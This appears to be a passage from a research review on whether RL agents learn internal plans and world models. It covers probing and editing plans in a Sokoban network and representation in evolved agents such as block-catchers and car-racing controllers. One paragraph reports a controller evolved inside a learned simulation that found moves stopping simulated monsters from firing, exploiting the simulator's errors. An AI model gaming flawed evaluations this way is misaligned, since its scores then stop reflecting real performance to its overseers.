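| One square of the network's memory | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the network's memory | 0.89 | 0.95 |

A single raw square is a weak baseline, because it doesn't show the surrounding walls or the distant targets. The comparison still helps address the concern that the probe computes the plan itself. A linear function of 32 numbers could not solve a Sokoban puzzle, so the network must already have brought information from the rest of the board to that square. Giving the probe the eight neighbouring squares as well roughly doubled its scores on the raw board but barely changed its scores on the network's memory, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

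The network appears to store its plan as routes on the board rather than as a list of its next ten actions. Probes for such a list had 64 times as many weights and saw a layer's entire memory, but they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

The decoded routes grew over successive ticks. Some extended forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets, and several often grew at once. In one puzzle, the first route involved pushing a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the network replaced it with a longer route that avoided the problem. Bush and colleagues take such cases as signs that the network evaluates its plans, though they chose and designed these examples by hand. In a broader test, they held the agent still for five steps in each of 1,000 puzzles, and the decoded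 plans became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

### What happened when researchers altered the plans

Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. Each probe associates an answer, such as "right" or "never", with a direction in activation space, and adding that direction to a square's activations should make the network represent that answer there. The researchers designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, then added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate move to the start of the long route. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route, which it would normally avoid.

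| Layer edited | Longer walk, probe's directions | Longer walk, random directions | Longer push, probe's directions | Longer push, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random directions had the same strength as the probe's, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the difference. Success rates also varied widely among the random directions. The plans decoded after an edit usually changed along with the behaviour, which suggests the agent took the long route because the network had formed a different plan.

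Another set of 200 puzzles tested whether an edit could improve the agent's play. A box stood beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lay at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocked the corridor. The agent solved none of these puzzles without extra time to think, but most of them with it. Instead of giving the agent extra time, Bush and colleagues made an edit at one square that caused the network to represent a future step into the corridor. When the edit was made at a suitable layer and strength, the agent moved the box out of the way and solved puzzles it had failed without extra time. An edit about where the agent would walk changed what it did with a box, as we would expect if the network checks the parts of its plan against one another.

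### When planning appears during training

The researchers also examined the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, fitting new probes each time and counting how many additional puzzles the agent solved when it had five steps to think. Its plans became easier to decode as the benefit of extra thinking time grew, and the network began to benefit reliably only once its plans were fairly easy to decode. Over the same period, it developed the ability to improve a plan between the first and fifteenth extra tick.

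Many abilities improve early in training, so a correlation between two of them is weak evidence that one depends on the other. This correlation is more persuasive because the editing experiments had already shown that the decoded plans affect behaviour. It is also evidence about how gradient descent reaches such a structure, since the ability to plan improved gradually along with performance, without a long period in which the agent gained nothing from it.

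Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network gained most of the benefit from extra time within the first 70 million steps of training. After that, the benefit kept growing on hard puzzles but slowly shrank on medium ones. They suspect that the network had learned when to delay on its own. Their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began within the first five steps, when the decoded plans were poor, and the plans improved 60% faster during the circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers first held the agent still for six steps, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. Training therefore seems to have favoured a behaviour whose only benefit is more time for computation, because a bad push can reduce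 the reward more than a few wasted steps do.

### How the network builds a route

The 2024 study also tested the plans on hard puzzles instead of specially designed ones. The probe for box movements predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Edits based on it produced the intended push in 49% of cases. The agent often refused pushes that would have trapped a box, and counting an edit as successful if at least one safe alternative push worked raised the success rate to 82.5%. For the probe that predicted the agent's own movements, the two success rates were only 7% and 21%.

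*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this weakness by inspecting the same network's 96 *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square. In many of them, a high number at a square means that the agent will move, or push a box, in a particular direction from there. The researchers could read the plan from these channels without fitting a probe. The earlier probes had also put weight on channels that only correlated with the plan. Editing the relevant channels directly changed the agent's own movements in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the probe.

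This largely answers the doubt that a probe might compute the plan, because no probe remains. The researchers also erased what the channels carried over from earlier steps. Erasing it in the 59 channels that carry routes cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 cut the share by 10.5%. Erasing it in only 37 of the route channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

The weights between these channels show how the network builds routes. Suppose a box stands at the left end of a clear row of six squares, with a target at the right end. To plan the pushes, the network has to mark the first five squares "push right". It starts with marks on the first square, where the box is, and on the fifth, next to the target. One set of weights copies a mark to the square on its right, and another copies it to the square on its left. The first round of copying marks the second and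 fourth squares, and the second round completes the route by marking the third. Extending the route only from the box would take four rounds.

If a wall blocks the row, the network gives that square a negative number. The same weights spread the negative number back along the route, which erases the route and lets another take its place. Other weights make competing routes suppress each other until one remains. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two equally good routes stayed active.

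These weights represent where a move leads and which moves a wall prevents, so they contain part of the transition function. Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found only some components of an environment model, and they couldn't interpret 21 of the channels. Nothing they describe computes the full next board. The agent does use the part of the model in these weights, though, which the reconstruction proofs of Richens and colleagues could not establish for any agent. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-building weights by 1.4, the agent solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

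The 2025 study also overturned an earlier conclusion. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had found no sign that the network compares several plans before picking one, though they said their confidence was low. The competition between routes is such a comparison, but an unusual one, because the network doesn't mark longer routes more weakly even though the training reward penalises every step. Instead, a shorter route tends to win because its two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, with a learned measure of value that differs slightly from the reward. That seems reasonable if optimisation includes any process that builds and selects plans, but the network doesn't predict the total reward of each route and choose the highest.

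### How much the architecture supplies

The DRC suits Sokoban well. Its memory has a place for every square, and its convolutions build in the assumptions that the same rules hold everywhere and that squares mainly affect their neighbours. Both are true of Sokoban's transition function, so the designers supplied part of the model. The repeated ticks also provide time to extend a route. The network had to learn the rest in training, including what to store in each channel, which way to extend a route and what should stop the extension.

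Guez and colleagues trained several other networks on the same puzzles:

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC, three layers and three ticks | 80% | 99% |
| Deep convolutional network with shortcut connections (ResNet), no memory | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| Network designed to simulate future steps | 21% | 84% |
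| LSTM without a spatial layout, three layers and three ticks | 5% | 74% |
| Network designed to imitate a standard planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The LSTM had memory and repeated ticks, but its success rate was 25 percentage points lower than the DRC's. In a separate test, a simpler LSTM of this kind gained nothing from extra time. A spatial layout therefore matters a great deal in this puzzle. Architecture does not decide everything, though, because the network in the last row was built around a planning algorithm and did worst of all. Benefiting from extra time is a behavioural sign of planning, and the LSTM solved nearly three-quarters of the puzzles without it. An agent can therefore do fairly well with no planning that such a test can detect, though this doesn't prove that the LSTM had no model.

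Bush and colleagues looked for plans in other designs. A DRC with nine layers and a single tick still represented future pushes, mainly in its later layers, and solved 5.3% more medium puzzles when it had time to think. One with a single layer and nine ticks gained only 0.8%, although its plans were also decodable. They then examined a 24-block ResNet, which has no recurrence. Its plans for boxes became easier to decode up to about the tenth block, and its plans for the agent's own movements up to about the sixteenth. Edits in the first block were very successful. A deep enough network can therefore refine a plan from layer to layer without recurrence.

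But all these networks keep the board's layout, and the evidence from other games is limited. Bush and colleagues report preliminary probing results for a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man, which is also played on a grid. The blind navigation agents show that a network can learn to track its surroundings in a memory with no spatial layout. Bush and colleagues consider it still an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an environment that does not match its design.

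## What has been found inside evolved agents

The navigation and Sokoban agents learned by gradient descent. A genetic algorithm uses only scores, so evolved agents are a stricter test of whether selection for performance alone can produce an internal model. Researchers have looked for one in small evolved networks that catch falling blocks and, less thoroughly, in a larger network that drives a racing car. They mainly checked whether the networks contained information about the state of the environment.

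### Measuring what the sensors leave out

An agent's internal activity can correlate with its environment simply because it copies the sensors. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, therefore count only the information that internal states carry beyond what the sensors currently show. Their measure of representation is equivalent to

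$$R = H(E \mid S) - H(E \mid S, M),$$

where $E$ is the state of the environment, $S$ the sensor readings and $M$ the state of the agent's internal and motor nodes. The first term is the uncertainty about the environment that remains once we know the sensor readings. The second is what remains once we also know the agent's internal state.

Suppose the forager's beetle is out of sight and equally likely to be under either log. The sensors leave 1 bit of uncertainty about where it is. If the forager remembers a sighting from two minutes ago, its memory is right 82% of the time, which reduces that to 0.68 bits, so $R$ is 0.32 bits. A camera has an $R$ of zero because its state depends entirely on its current input.

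Marstaller and colleagues applied the measure to an agent on the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid. Blocks fall diagonally, one at a time, and land after 20 steps. The agent, which moves at most one square per step, has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. Its four sensors point straight up, with a gap of two squares in the middle, so five of the eight patterns they can show don't reveal which kind of block is above. Marstaller and colleagues report that the task requires memory but don't show the data.

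The experiment evolved two kinds of network, each with four sensors, ten internal nodes and two motor nodes. In one kind, the nodes are connected by logic gates, each of which can apply any yes-or-no rule to up to four inputs. The other is a neural network, whose nodes add up weighted inputs and squash the total into a fixed range. Mutations could change the wiring of both. Each kind had 200 runs of 10,000 generations, with a population of 100. Every network was tested on all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction, and each correct decision multiplied its chance of being copied by 1.21.

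After each run, the researchers traced the ancestors of the best final network back to the initial random network. On average, $R$ rose along with fitness in both kinds of network. Many quantities grow during evolution, so comparing the final networks of different runs is more informative.

| | Logic gates | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a perfect score | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
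| Best score | 80 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Rank correlation between fitness and $R$ across final networks | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Information about the next action in the current sensor readings | Fell after an early rise | Rose slightly |

Logic-gate networks with more representation generally performed better. Among the neural networks, there was no reliable relationship between representation and performance, and the small negative correlation could easily be due to chance. Yet the best neural network made only three mistakes, while an agent that never caught anything would make 40.

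### Architecture or measurement?

Marstaller and colleagues suspect that neural networks form memories less easily than logic-gate networks because a neuron can compute only a limited range of functions. For example, one of their perfect logic-gate networks has a node that turns on when exactly one of two other nodes was on a step earlier. One of those two is a sensor, and the other depends partly on the neighbouring sensor's state a step before that. Comparing the two could help the network tell which way a block is moving. A single neuron can't compute this "exactly one" function, so a neural network would need several neurons, and several suitable mutations, to do the same.

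In an earlier experiment with neural networks with fixed wiring, $R$ stayed roughly constant while fitness increased, though again Marstaller and colleagues don't show the data. If the result is right, selection can improve behaviour for a long time without increasing this kind of representation.

The measure may also explain part of the difference. Neurons in these networks take values between −1 and 1, and the researchers rounded them to 0 or 1 before calculating $R$. Their argument that this introduces no bias applies to very fine rounding, whereas rounding to a single bit can discard information but never add it. If a neuron settled at 0.2 for blocks moving left and 0.9 for blocks moving right, both values would round to 1, and the neuron would seem to carry no information about direction. Logic-gate nodes are already 0 or 1, so they lose no information.

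Marstaller and colleagues also chose which facts about the environment to count. They reduced 1,600 possible situations to four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor is active, which side of the agent the block is on, whether it is large or small, and which way it is moving. The first can be read directly from the sensors, so only the other three can add to $R$ at a given moment. Keeping track of the block's height would add little to a network's $R$. They acknowledge that the list reflects their own view of what matters.

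$R$ can overstate representation too. A network whose internal nodes took a different pattern in each of the 1,600 situations would get the highest possible score, even if the patterns were scrambled and the network couldn't use them. The researchers measured 100,000 random networks of each kind as a baseline. The best evidence that the logic-gate networks use their internal states is in the last row of the table. As these networks evolved, their actions depended less on the latest sensor readings, so something inside them must have had more influence.

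The networks mostly stored information about the recent past. In both kinds, internal states carried more information about the environment one step earlier than about the present, and more still about two steps earlier, but less about three. Marstaller and colleagues point out that an agent needs at least two steps to judge a block's direction. They did not test whether any network represented where the block would go next, and catching a small block may not require that prediction. The block and the agent can both move one square sideways per step, so an agent underneath a small block can catch it by moving in the same direction.

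### A racing car with a ready-made model

Designers can also give an agent a world model and let evolution determine how the agent uses it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* for a game in which a car drives around randomly generated tracks. The agent earns 1,000 points for covering a whole track and loses 0.1 points per frame. An average of 900 points over 100 tracks counts as solving the game.

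"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used SGD to train two networks on 10,000 recorded episodes of random driving in a car-racing game. A vision network compressed each image into 32 numbers, and a recurrent memory network with 256 units learned to predict the next 32 numbers from the past ones and the car's actions. Neither was trained on reward. An evolution strategy then found the 867 weights of a controller that turned the 32 numbers and the memory network's activity into steering, acceleration and braking. The agent scored 906 ± 21 (mean and spread across tracks). Without the memory network, it scored 632 ± 251 and wobbled on sharp corners.

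Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the improvement to the memory's information about what will happen next. In the blog post *World Models*, Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan tested this by rebuilding the agent and leaving the memory network untrained. With random weights in the memory, the car scored 870 ± 120. Their own trained version scored 860 ± 120, and it is the fair comparison because they had less computing power than Ha and Schmidhuber. Over 100 tracks, a difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

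Their explanation is that a single image doesn't show how fast the car is going. Even a random memory keeps traces of earlier images, and a controller can extract the speed from these. The network would probably also score above zero on $R$, since it holds information about the environment that the current image lacks. So the racing game rewards a memory of the recent past but doesn't seem to reward learning the dynamics.

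In a second experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a memory network to simulate a shooting game and evolved a controller entirely inside the simulation. The agent has to dodge fireballs for up to 2,100 steps. When the simulation had almost no randomness, the controller survived for 2,086 steps there but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. In early trials, the controller had found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. With more randomness in the simulation, it survived for 918 steps there and 1,092 in the real game. Selection therefore favored controllers that exploited the simulation's errors when doing so raised the score, and these errors went uncorrected because the network was no longer learning.

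### Evolving every part on score alone

In *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, Risi and Stanley (2019) kept the design of Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent but did not train it to predict. A genetic algorithm with a population of 200 evolved the vision, memory and controller together, more than a million weights, using only the racing score. The best agent scored 888 ± 66 after 1,000 generations and 903 ± 72 after 200 more with smaller mutations. Its final average was indistinguishable from Ha and Schmidhuber's 906, but its scores varied more from track to track.

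Each mutation changed all three parts in some runs and only one part in others. Changing all the parts at once brought faster progress at first, but the three runs that changed one part at a time all finished ahead. All the parts started with random weights rather than at zero, so a change to one could help without a matching change to another.

Risi and Stanley tested what the evolved vision network had kept by freezing it and training a decoder to redraw the original images from its 32-number codes. The decoder could redraw different stretches of road from these codes, but not from the output of a random vision network. Selection on score alone had therefore led the network to preserve the layout of the road. Risi and Stanley then plotted the codes from one drive so that similar codes appeared close together. Right turns formed one group, and left turns and straight stretches formed another.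 They conclude that the network gives similar codes to situations that call for similar actions, much as interface theory would predict. But images of right turns also look alike, so the grouping may come from appearance rather than from what the car has to do.

The evidence about the evolved memory is weaker. Risi and Stanley measured how far the average activity of its 256 units departed from normal during a drive. The departures were larger near corners, which they take as confirmation that predicting future images matters most when the car must react quickly. However, the images also change more near corners, and that would make the activity of almost any recurrent network that received them change more too. They don't report the same measurement for a random memory.

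The design gives another reason for doubt. The controller reads the memory's internal activity but not its predictions, so the weights that turn this activity into a prediction have no effect on driving. SGD trained those weights in Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, but in Risi and Stanley's, mutations to them were neutral, so selection could not make the predictions accurate. The activity might still contain the information needed for accurate prediction, but testing this would require a new decoder, or a new policy trained inside the evolved memory, as Freeman and colleagues did with their networks. Risi and Stanley call training a policy this way an important next step.

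They also tried evolving only the controller, with random vision and random memory, and the car never learned to drive. Chang and Futagami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convolutional Reservoir Computing*, succeeded with a different set of random parts, so the earlier failure may not mean that evolution had to build useful internal parts. Their vision and memory each produced 512 numbers, and they chose the scale of the random connections so that traces of past inputs would neither vanish quickly nor grow out of control. An evolution strategy then found the controller's 3,075 weights.

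| Agent | Vision | Memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber | Trained by SGD | Trained by SGD to predict | 906 ± 21 |
| Ha and Schmidhuber | Trained by SGD | None | 632 ± 251 |
| Rebuilt version in *World Models* | Trained by SGD | Trained by SGD to predict | 860 ± 120 |
| Rebuilt version in *World Models* | Trained by SGD | Random | 870 ± 120 |
| Risi and Stanley | Evolved | Evolved | 903 ± 72 |
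| Risi and Stanley | Random | Random | Failed to drive |
| Chang and Futagami | Random | Random | 902 ± 21 |
| Chang and Futagami | Random | None | 864 ± 79 |

The controller evolved in every case. Each score comes from a single agent driving 100 tracks, so small differences between rows are weak evidence about the methods. An agent can solve this game with a trained predictive model, with parts evolved on score alone, or with random, untrained parts, so we can't conclude from Risi and Stanley's score that their agent evolved a model of the dynamics. Vision is the only part of the agent that their tests show evolution improved.

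Random parts did less well in the shooting game, where much of the scene is out of view. Chang and Futagami's agent survived for 922 steps on average, compared with 1,092 for the agent that Ha and Schmidhuber evolved in simulation. Chang and Futagami suggest that a model that represents several possible futures is more useful in this game. The gap is only suggestive, because results varied between episodes by about 450 steps for one agent and 556 for the other.

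### Evolution without a score

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to natural selection, which has no fitness function written in advance. Its simulated worlds have up to a million squares and more than 60,000 agents, which receive no reward. The agents need water, energy and a material called biomass, and one that gathers enough can produce a child with a mutated copy of its network. Agents die of thirst, hunger, old age or attacks by others.

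On a map with sea on one side and land on the other, agents that wandered ashore often failed to find their way back. Their bodies left biomass on the land, until too little remained in the water to support the population. The biomass on land was available to any agent that could walk inland, eat and return. Bejjani and colleagues considered this "mining" to have emerged when the biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. They ran each condition four times, with and without a compass that showed the agents which way they were facing.

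| Squares per side | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

When the researchers divided the same total area into 4, 16 or 64 separate worlds, agents with a compass learned to mine in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but much less reliably in the smallest. In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, John (2026) quotes Aaron Walsman, who led the study, as explaining that a larger population is less likely to die out early and so has more time to develop new behaviour.

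Sight changed behaviour as well. In an ocean world with 512 squares per side, agents that could see the squares around them spent 53% of their time eating, compared with 40% for blind agents, and 26% moving, compared with 42%. Sighted populations were more than twice as large. Sighted agents attacked a third as often, but killed about 0.75 agents per attack rather than 0.38. The attack figures are hard to interpret, because one attack hits a 3 × 3 area and blind agents sometimes crowd together. In some smaller worlds, blind agents killed more per attack than sighted ones.

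Bejjani and colleagues did not test for internal models. They gave every agent a network without memory, although its weights can encode lasting facts, such as the direction of the sea. Mining may need little more than such facts. An agent senses how much water it is carrying, so it could walk inland when it has plenty and towards the sea when it runs low. Its water level would then record, in its body rather than its network, how long it had been away from the sea. The results from other maps are consistent with this explanation. Mining emerged in every run on an island and an isthmus, where walking steadily east or west always leads to water, but in only two of four runs around a lake and three of four along a channel, where no such simple rule works.

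An older simulation shows how near-optimal foraging can arise without any agent judging the whole environment. Griffith and Yaeger (2011), in *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures*, evolved populations in a world with two bands of food. Ecological theory predicts that a band with 70% of the food should attract 70% of the foragers, and it did. But when the researchers made food grow back wherever an agent had just eaten it, nearly all the agents moved to the richer band. They think this happened because food was always easier to find there, however many agents came. A tendency to go where food is easiest to find would produce both results. Griffith and Yaeger measured where agents went but did not test whether the agents' networks represented the amount of food in each band.

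### Evolution and gradient descent on the same task

Comparing the two fully equipped racing agents does not isolate the effect of using SGD or evolution, even though the agents share a design and have nearly equal scores. Ha and Schmidhuber used SGD to train for prediction, while Risi and Stanley evolved their agent for reward, so any difference between the agents' internal representations could come from the objective instead of the search method. The two skull networks from the Picbreeder study produced the same output, but they were not agents and had no environment to model.

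Few studies compare gradient descent and evolution more directly. In *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, Hintze and Adami examined recurrent networks produced by both methods and found that information takes more concentrated paths through the evolved ones. The networks therefore differ in internal organisation, but the path information takes does not show what it is about. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025) compares how well the two approaches transfer skills to new tasks, but, as in the Banyan experiment, better transfer need not come from a better model of the environment.

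The block-catching task would suit a fuller test. Researchers could train the same neural network with a genetic algorithm and with a policy gradient, stop each at the same score, and compare $R$ in both with $R$ in untrained copies, without rounding the neurons to one bit. Equal scores matter because the logic-gate networks in the original experiment had both higher fitness and higher $R$ than the neural networks, so that experiment can't separate the effect of a network's design from the effect of how well it had learned the task. Researchers could then change a stored "moving left" to "moving right" and see whether the agent went the other way. Marstaller and colleagues describe a cruder intervention, forcing a node to stay on or off to see whether it affects fitness, which identifies the nodes a network needs but not what they represent.
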